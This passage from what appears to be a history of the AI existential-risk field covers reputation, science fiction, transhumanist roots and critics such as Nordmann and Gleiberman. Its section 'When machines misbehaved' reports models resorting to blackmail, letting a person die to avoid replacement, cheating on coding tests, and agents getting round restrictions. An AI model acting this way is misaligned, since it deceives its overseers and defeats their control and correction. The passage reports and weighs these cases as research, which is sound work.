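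Coyne's post also showed how reputation spreads. He mentioned Price's position at CSER and mocked the Templeton Foundation for paying for "this stuff". Price had helped found a centre that would lend credibility to doubtful subjects, but his interest in an even more doubtful one gave Coyne a reason to mock the centre's funder.

### Which fringe claims deserve protection

Someone who accepts all of Price's argument still has to decide whom to protect. To apply a threshold of one in twenty, somebody has to estimate the probability. If a subject is in a reputation trap, most mainstream scientists haven't studied the evidence. Those who have are often enthusiasts, because few other people would take the risk. Price advises outsiders to watch the people closest to the research, which is probably part of why he was too optimistic about Rossi.

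A commissioned panel of outsiders is a better guide. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess cold fusion, and a third of them found the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. They agreed almost unanimously that funders should consider individual, well-designed proposals. The review gives decent support to Price's modest claim that the subject deserved a look, but not to his figure of 80 per cent.

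The threshold also depends on the stakes. Price's rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For human extinction, the threshold could fall so low that almost any story about the end of the world would pass. A funder with money for ten projects would then need some other way to choose among hundreds. Currie's definition of creativity doesn't help here, since he concedes that it doesn't obviously distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one.

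False alarms can also do harm. Currie notes that a technology that gets "a whiff of the illegitimate" can quickly lose researchers and funding. If the warning was wrong, everyone who would have benefited from the technology loses out. Price thinks we lose very little by looking into a mistaken idea, and for cold fusion this is about right. Investigating a possible danger does much less damage than announcing it, so Price's argument is a stronger case for quiet research than for public warnings.

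One practical approach is to judge people by how they treat criticism instead of how strange their claims are. Coyne reports that Rossi refused to let scientists take his device apart, even when they offered to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's teams, by contrast, published a negative result after years of work. A funder could prefer people who behave like Google's teams without first deciding whether cold fusion is possible. In 2012 the people worried about superintelligence had no device to inspect, but they could set out their arguments clearly, answer critics and say what would change their minds.

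### Endorsements as evidence

Holden Karnofsky judged the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, by standards of this kind. He helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and its readers kept asking him about the institute. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's dangers, but he didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors. In a conversation the following year, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn cited an endorsement from Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen" to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

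In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that if the institute argued its enormous claims well, it ought to have more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky could find no public statement of either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak, he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might have supported the institute because they liked its conferences.

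Karnofsky's main objections were to the arguments themselves. The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that people could safely let it pursue. He thought switching on such a machine would end badly more than 90 per cent of the time, because nobody could test the theory first. He also asked why an advanced AI had to pursue goals at all. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. The institute had published almost nothing on why a more powerful system couldn't work the same way. Finally, he thought the institute's scenario relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities that nobody had properly argued for.

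He also criticised the organisation. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It had few achievements that an outsider could check, and when people rejected its arguments, it tended to blame their reasoning instead of improving its own case. George Combe had explained the anatomists' rejection of phrenology similarly. Some supporters said the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of being right. Karnofsky rejected this, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too. He still considered existential risk a promising cause and planned to investigate it further.

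The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and said that its objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. His first reply to the published post added that the institute was going through "comprehensive changes". He and Yudkowsky later posted longer responses that continued to dispute the comparison with tools like Google Maps. Karnofsky counted the initial concession in the institute's favour, and no endorsement had given him that kind of response to criticism.

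Whether a lack of endorsements counts against an argument depends on whether experts would have endorsed it if it were good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts publicly endorse 60 per cent of the sound arguments in a field and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. An endorsement then favours soundness by 6 to 1, and silence favours unsoundness by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1. If the field is in a reputation trap and fear cuts both rates to a fifth, to 12 and 2 per cent, an endorsement still favours soundness by 6 to 1, but silence favours unsoundness by only 98 to 88, which is almost no evidence. So if Price was right about the trap, Karnofsky could infer very little from the institute's shortage of famous supporters, though he had better grounds for conclusions based on the arguments he had read himself.

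Endorsements are also less informative when people give them without accepting the claim. The advisers to CSER's Templeton project included Nick Bostrom, the economist Partha Dasgupta and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Russell's support was good evidence that the worry about AI was reasonable, because he knew the field and had warned that people might struggle to control advanced systems. Other supporters were less worried. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price named the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden as a great supporter of the centre who thought human-level general AI unlikely in this century or the next. He guessed that the risks from AI and synthetic biology were each somewhere between zero and 10 per cent, but added that he was a philosopher and had based most of his estimate on talking to people who knew more. Price was open about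 all this, but a newspaper reader who saw only Price's title and a list of advisers might have assumed that they had all examined the case for AI risk and agreed with it.

The borrowed standing did help to build an institution. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director, said in the same series of interviews that traditional funders found such work hard to support, and that Templeton's money had been "absolutely central". The money paid for five postdoctoral researchers, and the centre then found funding elsewhere for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Other universities took up the subject too. In *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list new institutes or groups at Kyoto and Freiburg, and courses or workshops at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard.

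British universities have to describe the wider effects of their research for a national assessment that influences their public funding. The University of Cambridge's 2021 submission, *Existential Risk*, credits CSER with getting governments and AI companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk. Universities write these submissions to win money and prestige, so they have every reason to present their work favourably. Six of the twelve items of supporting evidence are testimonials, mostly from people who had worked with the centre or been helped by it. One came from the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk.

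Some of the claims are better supported than others. The centre's researchers helped create a parliamentary group on future generations, which a paper by a Cambridge doctoral student and her co-authors had recommended. The university also says that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", referring to a report that the centre wrote with the Future of Humanity Institute. The delay came after the report, but the university doesn't show that OpenAI would otherwise have published sooner.

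Its most striking example is Dasgupta, who helped organise a workshop at the Vatican in 2014 and urged the Pope to speak about climate change. A report from the workshop partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. But the centre probably gained more standing from Dasgupta than it gave him, since he had been at Cambridge since 1992, twenty years before CSER existed, and climate change was already a respectable subject.

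## Separating the field from science fiction

Newspapers illustrated their 2012 reports of a planned Cambridge centre with red-eyed robot heads. One headline used the phrase "Terminator centre". Another read, "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", which was probably a garbled version of Jaan Tallinn's remark about his own pessimistic moments. An English professor who studied superheroes mocked the plan in an open letter in The Hooded Utilitarian, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*. The professor wrote that it was rare to find anyone willing to look sillier than a scholar of superheroes, in reply to the centre's plea that people stop treating intelligent machines as "the stuff of science fiction".

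Cambridge's reputation had partly caused the problem. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the headlines, observes that "staid old Cambridge" looking at wild threats makes a good story, whether or not anyone believes it. Journalists then use the best-known image of automation gone wrong, copy each other, and form their own idea of the subject from the pictures. Researchers could explain clearly that they were worried about something else and still appear beside a picture of a Terminator.

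### The silliness heuristic

The author of the Oxford post also wanted to know why readers laugh. People can't investigate every claim they hear, so they judge many of them by surface features and dismiss some as "just silly". The post calls this shortcut the silliness heuristic and distinguishes four reasons for using it:

- Epistemic: the claim sounds absurd, or no credible expert seems to support it.
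- Practical: it would make no difference to the listener if the claim were true.
- Social: taking the claim seriously would make the listener look foolish, or link them with people of low status.
- Political: the claim offends the listener's community, or discussing it might do harm.

Of the reasons for calling a claim silly, only the epistemic one has much to do with whether the claim is true, and even then people usually compare the claim with other silly things they have heard instead of estimating its probability. Claims also seem silly by association, so a sound argument about AI will seem as silly as a bad film if it reminds people of one.

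Rejecting ideas because they sound absurd often works. If somebody asked for a grant to study the risk that demonologists will destroy the world, most of us would rightly refuse without reading the application. But our sense of the absurd comes from experience, so it is least reliable about things that have never happened. The post compares AI to a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, where experts disagree widely about the odds. Most people would happily pay astronomers to find out more. Experts disagreed about AI too, but few of the people who laughed at the risk had checked what experts thought.

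A demonologist could also complain that people laugh before checking. The post's answer is that the effort spent checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter and how much later work the check could save. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how likely the claim seems, and the same is true of Price's threshold of one in twenty.

The author also considered how researchers could avoid ridicule. They could use dull terms to avoid press attention, but funders might not be interested either. They could talk only to important people, but such people are often more afraid than others of looking foolish. They could play down everything surprising in their work, but they would soon be trying to silence colleagues who mentioned the radical parts, or doing "borderwork" to show that those colleagues weren't proper researchers. The author preferred to lead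 people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, and admitted that this might take a lifetime.

### Good stories and fictional evidence

Researchers had their own reasons for distrusting films. In 2002, Bostrom warned of good-story bias. Most of what people hear about the future comes from fiction, so the scenarios that novelists and screenwriters like may come to feel realistic. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and with nobody to replace it, though Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors. Someone who suspects this bias in themselves should shift some probability from exciting scenarios to boring ones, and perhaps raise their estimate of the total risk.

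Bostrom introduced the bias as a supposition, and he called research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy". There is better evidence for the availability heuristic, the more general habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Intelligence Explosion's *Not Built to Think About AI* applies it to films about AI and cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

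Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and called it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence. He complained that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated these stories like historical cases, as though machines had already rebelled on some other planet, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies. He once made the same mistake in an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer. When somebody mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and wasn't very powerful, Yudkowsky briefly forgot that this was fiction and protested that the character had lost most of his hardware.

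One of his objections was that a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details, and every detail makes the whole less likely. If a plot depends on twenty independent details and each has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about one in a million. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked out one specific possibility before finding any reason to prefer it. Worst of all, in his view, borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations.

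These warnings also apply to the researchers' own scenarios. A superintelligence that outwits humanity makes an exciting story, and *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) raises a similar worry about how strongly it holds people's attention. Bostrom himself used *Brave New World* to illustrate a world government that permanently stops progress. Still, an idea isn't false just because it appeals to screenwriters.

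### What the researchers said the danger was

The researchers also said that the films showed the wrong danger. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher who advised the Cambridge centre, worries that a machine's purposes may conflict with ours because people specified them badly. According to *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Preposterous Universe's introduction to an interview with him, he wants engineers to stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that learn what people want by observing human behaviour.

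A machine with a bad goal can cause harm without being conscious or hating anybody. Suppose a company tells a machine to deliver parcels as fast as possible and says nothing about pedestrians. If driving on the pavement saves a second, the machine has a reason to do it. A more capable machine would find more shortcuts of this kind, including some that its owners never thought to forbid. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could then no longer deliver parcels.

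This account presented a film plot as an engineering problem, which made it easier for scientists to endorse. In his endorsement of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Martin Rees praises a "respected leading authority" for "avoiding both hype and scaremongering". But the idea comes partly from folklore. The psychologist Steven Pinker notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of it when he warned about a machine that, like a genie, could learn and make its own decisions.

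The contrast with *The Terminator* is also weaker than it sounds. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and mocked stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Yudkowsky and the writer Sam Harris had drawn the same contrast in 2018. A pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, reread the scripts and found that the military computer Skynet attacks in the first film because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second because its operators panic and try to unplug it. It acts to protect itself, much as the delivery machine would.

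The film still differs from the researchers' account in that Skynet becomes "self aware", the humans have a fair chance of winning, and there is a time-travelling cyborg. But when researchers distanced their account from the film, they often did so by denying a motive that the film doesn't contain. Skluug suspects that they were afraid of sounding silly. This is a guess, but one example gives it some support. A *Vox* article said that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as if the machines would gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that by "influence" he had also meant control of the military, which makes his scenario more like the film than the article suggested.

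### Is the paperclip maximiser a story?

The field's most famous illustration is an invented scenario in which a superintelligence, given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, uses up the whole planet and everyone on it. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2015, the sociologist Steve Fuller doubted that this was a good place to start thinking about existential risk. He thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everybody.

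A thought experiment differs from a story in how people use it. Its author should state the assumptions so that readers can reject them, and readers should be able to change one factor while keeping the others fixed. The conclusion should also hold if the plot changes, because a scenario whose conclusion depends on details chosen for effect is only a story.

The paperclip example is a good argument that a machine could be extremely dangerous without being malicious. If we replace the paperclips with postage stamps, or with the mathematical problem in Bostrom's 2002 version, the machine still has no reason to spare us. The example does much less to show that disaster is likely. If the owner asks for a hundred paperclips instead of as many as possible, we need a further argument for why the machine wouldn't stop. If it becomes powerful over thirty years instead of overnight, people have time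 to notice what it is doing. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 objection that nobody had properly argued for a sudden jump in ability applies here too.

Critics of the field also use thought experiments. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to a religion and argued that it distracted people from real harms, such as companies' failure to pay the translators whose work trains translation software. He asked readers to imagine cheap, 3-D-printed drones that kill people. In one version teenagers or terrorists control the drones, and in the other an AI does. Because the drones kill people in both versions, he concluded that they were the problem and the AI hardly mattered.

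Lanier rightly changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. But without the drones, the teenagers are stuck, while a sufficiently capable AI might design another weapon. His conclusion holds only if the AI is no more resourceful than the teenagers, which is what the two sides disagree about. MIRI responded to the discussion that followed his essay in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), complaining that some participants had misunderstood the standard case and probably hadn't had time to read *Superintelligence*.

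Even a published story can sometimes support an argument. In Eileen Gunn's "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", Margaret, an office worker, pays for radical genetic changes to help her get a promotion, and readers can see that the changes probably won't improve her life. The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that we resemble Margaret closely enough to conclude that such changes would probably be a mistake for us too. People can debate that resemblance without relying on the story.

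Yudkowsky has been much more willing to explain his ideas through fiction. In 2025 he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the chapter with the main argument contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and almost no empirical research. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company that some people accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Still, they are right that the parables can't count as evidence. The book's central claim is that training won't reliably give an AI the motives its makers intended. Removing the aliens wouldn't weaken that claim, but readers would still want to see the evidence for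 it.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

The most careful attack on this style of reasoning came from outside the debate about AI risk. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, developed it from a talk at a conference on human enhancement in Oxford. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a habit of treating an "if" as a "when". A writer begins a sentence with something that might conceivably happen and ends it with a consequence that demands attention now, forgetting that the event was only a possibility.

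One of Nordmann's examples concerned ageing. If we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether refusing to do so was a kind of murder. He showed how easily this could turn into the claim that anyone who doubted the research today was an accomplice to murder. Another example came from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words with their brain activity. The best speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute a few years later. According to the minutes, if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020.

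Nordmann thought that such writing misled people about what was likely and wasted ethical concern, which he considered scarce. He contrasted it with the debate about global warming, in which people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than writing an ethics for life under water.

Nordmann criticised Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain outcome as if it were as likely as not, and of shifting the burden of proof as creationists do. The accusation is a little unfair, because one can consider a possibility without thinking it has an even chance. But Nordmann was right that, since we can't quite rule out demons either, being unable to rule something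 out is a weak reason for spending money on it.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work was leading, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She considered the focus on speculation a distraction and argued that ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favour preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

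Roache wins the argument about whether to speculate at all. Under a rule against speculation, people in 2007 would have had to ignore human-level AI, which Nordmann then called incredible. In August 2026, Air Mail's *The View from Here*, an article about Russell, remarked that we seem to have reached the point where people can't tell a machine from a human. But Roache's reply doesn't help much in choosing between speculations. A cost-benefit calculation needs probabilities, and Nordmann complained that writers supplied them by sleight of hand.

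### What recent critics found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this problem in the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases and found 233 papers, which they cut to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They borrowed Nordmann's "if and then" to describe the scenarios.

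Many of the papers tied the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. One predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Some people writing about AI risk, even in peer-reviewed journals, were evidently unaware of Russell's correction. Some papers also gave very precise probabilities. Two philosophers, for example, speculated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers argue that such numbers make guesses look scientific. They also found that almost no paper discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on. Most simply assumed that AI would keep improving.

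The review gives good evidence that much of the journal literature was weak. It is less informative about the field as a whole, where many arguments had appeared in books and on blogs. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so they would have missed engineers who worked on the same problems but kept extreme scenarios out of their technical papers. They are also careless about politics, listing the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped spread the idea of existential risk from AI, although he is one of its best-known opponents.

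Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, is harsher in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can supply forecasts. He thinks it has made certain ideas attractive to engineers whether or not those ideas are sound. He also says that many accounts of superintelligence would lose nothing if the word were replaced with "magic". This is a useful test. A scenario fails it if the machine gets whatever it needs because it is clever, with no explanation of how.

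Grba is less convincing about Bostrom's argument. Bostrom and Russell describe a machine that takes control because control helps it achieve some other goal, such as making paperclips. Grba objects that software built to pursue a set goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but their argument doesn't require it to.

### When machines misbehaved

Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, before several incidents made the subject look less like fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares listed some from 2025 in their appendix: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail; in a scenario Anthropic had invented, several companies' models had chosen to let a person die to avoid being replaced; and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had regularly cheated on programming tasks.

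Barnett and colleagues deny that these cases support the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares predicted alien motives, whereas blackmail and cheating are familiar human behaviour. The critics add that such behaviour is rare, and that developers have made their models much easier to control by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. This is a fair objection to the claim about alien motives, but a machine with ordinary human motives might still be dangerous, just as people can be.

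Models' cheating on tests is the best evidence for Russell's version of the danger. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass them without solving the problem, much as a delivery machine might learn to drive on the pavement. Even the critics count this among the most plausible future risks.

The blackmail and the scenario with the dying person need more caution because researchers set up the situations. A made-up situation can still be a proper experiment if researchers put a real model in it, change one detail at a time and count what happens. But the models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about treacherous computers, so a model may simply be continuing a familiar plot. That explanation works less well for the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, in which agents got round restrictions on real computer systems.

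These cases make it hard to argue that only fictional machines act against their makers' wishes. But they don't show that a more capable machine would pursue a bad goal consistently for years, hide it from everyone and defeat every attempt to correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which people can find and fix mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes to stop working once a machine is strong enough to resist them, and no incident so far has tested that prediction.

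## Separating the field from transhumanism

Existential risk researchers found it harder to distance themselves from transhumanism than from *The Terminator*, because several of the leading researchers had been transhumanists and some still were. By 2015, Nick Bostrom was best known for warning that technology might kill everyone, but he told Khatchadourian (2015) in the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, "My background is transhumanism." He described the movement's character as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading".

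### From the Extropian list to Oxford

The Extropians were a libertarian branch of transhumanism, named after "extropy", a word invented as the opposite of entropy. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. The Extropians hoped that technology, including superintelligent machines, would abolish disease, ageing and death.

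Much of their discussion took place on the institute's email list. Anders Sandberg was a regular, and Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student in London. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were far ahead of anything in print.

Early in 1998, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to serve transhumanists of every political persuasion. According to Bostrom, writing seven years later, they also wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" form of transhumanism, without the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association's early work fits this account. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its FAQ, which Bostrom produced as something close to a consensus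 document.

At this stage Bostrom wanted respectability for transhumanism itself, and he wrote his history of the movement partly to secure it. He traced transhumanism back to Renaissance humanism, Francis Bacon and Kant, and credited the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO. He distanced the movement from thinkers who mixed cosmology with religion, and said that answering big questions about the future required critical reason and scientific evidence.

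Alongside this boundary-work, Bostrom also criticised other transhumanists, holding them to the same standard as outsiders. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, had listed plastic surgery, constant travel and the rejection of family values among the signs that somebody was becoming posthuman. Bostrom remarked that nobody had satisfactorily explained why these would bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

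Transhumanism was also visible in the early work of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg was one of his first hires. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the researchers worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. They studied ways of improving people's thinking with European Union funding, and wrote a "roadmap" for copying a human brain into a computer. They published on catastrophic risks at the same time, and largely wound down the enhancement work only in the early 2010s, as AI began to advance faster.

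### The Singularity Institute changes its name

Eliezer Yudkowsky had also been an Extropian. His excitement about AI "had turned to terror" (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*), but his organisation kept the name Singularity Institute for about ten years afterwards. "The singularity" usually meant a sudden transformation of the world by self-improving AI, but to many people it also suggested Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in a 2005 best-seller that humans would merge with machines.

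In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought its conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and that the two had agreed on a new name for the institute to avoid confusion. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI also noted that university departments usually have very general names.

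The institute had also passed its rationality training to a separate organisation and now meant to concentrate on research. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), which announced its new website, described this as a move away from "movement-building" and said that the home page now prominently featured its research and advisers. The institute's mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

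MIRI didn't mention transhumanism in these explanations, but its supporters understood that the old name put people off. The LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* welcomed a name that wouldn't give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

The sale of the conference explains the timing of the name change, and the researchers' awkwardness helps explain the bland new name. The new emphasis on research also looks like a response to Holden Karnofsky's criticisms the year before. The renaming is poor evidence that the institute adopted AI safety as a disguise in 2013, since safety had been Yudkowsky's main concern for years.

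### What Bostrom told the New Yorker

Bostrom co-founded an association of futurists in 1998, but by 2015 he was separating his work from people like his old companions. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". He added that "futurists are a certain type".

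The reporter Khatchadourian followed Bostrom to the Royal Society in London, where he was due to speak to AI researchers. There Khatchadourian noticed a leather band around Bostrom's ankle, with the contact details of Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, on its buckle. Bostrom was a paying member, and two colleagues at the Oxford institute had signed up at the same time.

Bostrom's cryonics arrangement was private but not closely guarded. The band is useful only if strangers read it, and he had written sympathetically about cryonics in his 2005 history. The arrangement is still relevant to how people judge his advice, because someone who hopes future technology will revive him has a personal stake in that technology being developed and in it not causing human extinction first.

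In his talk that day, Bostrom avoided existential risk. He assured the audience that he was no Luddite and that it would be "tragic" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence to its full capacity, though he urged them to think about the ethical design of AI. Like Tyndall, he chose his emphasis to suit his listeners. But the danger and the promise were both part of his view that AI could bring an extraordinary future if people survived its arrival.

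He also told Khatchadourian that he usually dwelt on the danger because describing the pitfalls was more useful than deciding how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now". In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about a world in which superintelligence has gone well, and told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking.

### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at Antwerp, thinks the emphasis on danger was a strategy. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, some transhumanists realised in the late 1990s that the Extropians' libertarianism and boundless optimism had become a liability. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe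 and share them fairly, arguing that this would help transhumanists win public support.

Gleiberman describes two ways transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian. The first was to promise that technology would save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked possible donors whether a small donation would "do more good" anywhere else, and in 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to end ageing, argued that helping to cure it would save more lives than any other work. The second, which Gleiberman considers more effective, was to warn about catastrophe.

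Gleiberman calls the second method "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults early to protect it from criticism. People who keep warning that superintelligence could kill everyone are hard to accuse of naive enthusiasm for it, and they become the obvious people to ask about building it safely. If they add that somebody is bound to build it, discussion shifts to how to build it, and fewer people ask whether anyone should.

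Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* is central to the argument. He calculated that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner would make more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives possible, but he concluded that preventing catastrophe matters much more than speed. In a simplified example, if a civilisation would last a billion years and every year would be equally valuable, cutting the risk of losing it all by one percentage point would be worth as much as starting ten million years earlier.

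The argument for caution depends on the same hope of a vast future in space as the argument for haste, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk also counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. Gleiberman is right to draw attention to this. Most people want to prevent human extinction, but many don't want their descendants to become posthuman, and they may not realise that "reducing existential risk" can include both aims.

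Effective altruism comes in at the last stage. Gleiberman argues that newcomers joined to help people in poor countries, were then taught that future people matter equally and vastly outnumber everyone alive, and finally supported work on AI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and, in Gleiberman's view, started a race to build larger models. If so, money given for safety helped speed up AI. But Gleiberman allows that such effects may have been inadvertent, and a bad result doesn't show what the donors intended.

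Émile Torres, co-author of the history that divides the field into three waves, makes a related criticism. Torres formerly supported longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Ough reports that Torres and other critics believe eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity, lies behind the movement. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also argued that transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism belong to one family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres objects to transhumanists' aims themselves, whereas Gleiberman mainly accuses transhumanists of disguising their aims.

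### Concealment or a change of mind

To show concealment, a critic would need something like private messages in which researchers called safety a way to get enhancement accepted, or accounts showing that they secretly spent safety money on other things. Removing their old papers would also be suspicious, as would starting to issue warnings only when funders asked for them. People who have really changed their minds can usually say what persuaded them, and they often tell old friends things the friends don't want to hear. Somebody may also keep the same goal but talk about a different part of it, which seems to describe Bostrom best.

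Hughes's advice is the nearest thing to a plan. He recommended a message partly because it would win support, but he probably believed it too, since he went on to write a book, *Citizen Cyborg*, in favour of a more equal transhumanism. Gleiberman shows that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later said similar things about safety, but not that they were following Hughes.

The dates are also evidence against the idea that Bostrom turned to safety for appearances. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, mainly for other transhumanists. He warned that such machines might be dangerous and that people would probably build them even without a guarantee of safety. His readers wanted these machines and could do little to make him respectable. He was also studying existential risks by 2001, a year before Hughes gave his advice.

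Nearly all of Gleiberman's evidence about what transhumanists wanted comes from work they published under their own names. Anyone could read *Astronomical Waste* or Bostrom's history of the movement, so the comparison to a Trojan horse, whose contents were hidden, doesn't fit well. The complaint is more convincing as one about emphasis, because someone who joined effective altruism to buy mosquito nets might not have known there was anything else to look up, and publishing openly in a specialist journal wouldn't have helped them much.

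Yudkowsky's change of mind is clearer. Gleiberman quotes Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to AI wiping us out. Seven years later, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person can hold both views by wanting superintelligence to be built eventually, but not now. But given the book, it seems unlikely that the warnings were meant to help the technology get built.

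People outside transhumanism had similar worries. Alan Turing said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and Norbert Wiener and Stuart Russell raised their own versions of the concern. Even if only transhumanists had worried, the argument could still be sound, and readers would have to examine it to find out. The researchers' background matters more when they ask readers to trust their judgement. A reader who can't check Bostrom's view of the odds of disaster, or of which futures count as a loss, has good reason to ask what he hopes for.

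### The 1996 email

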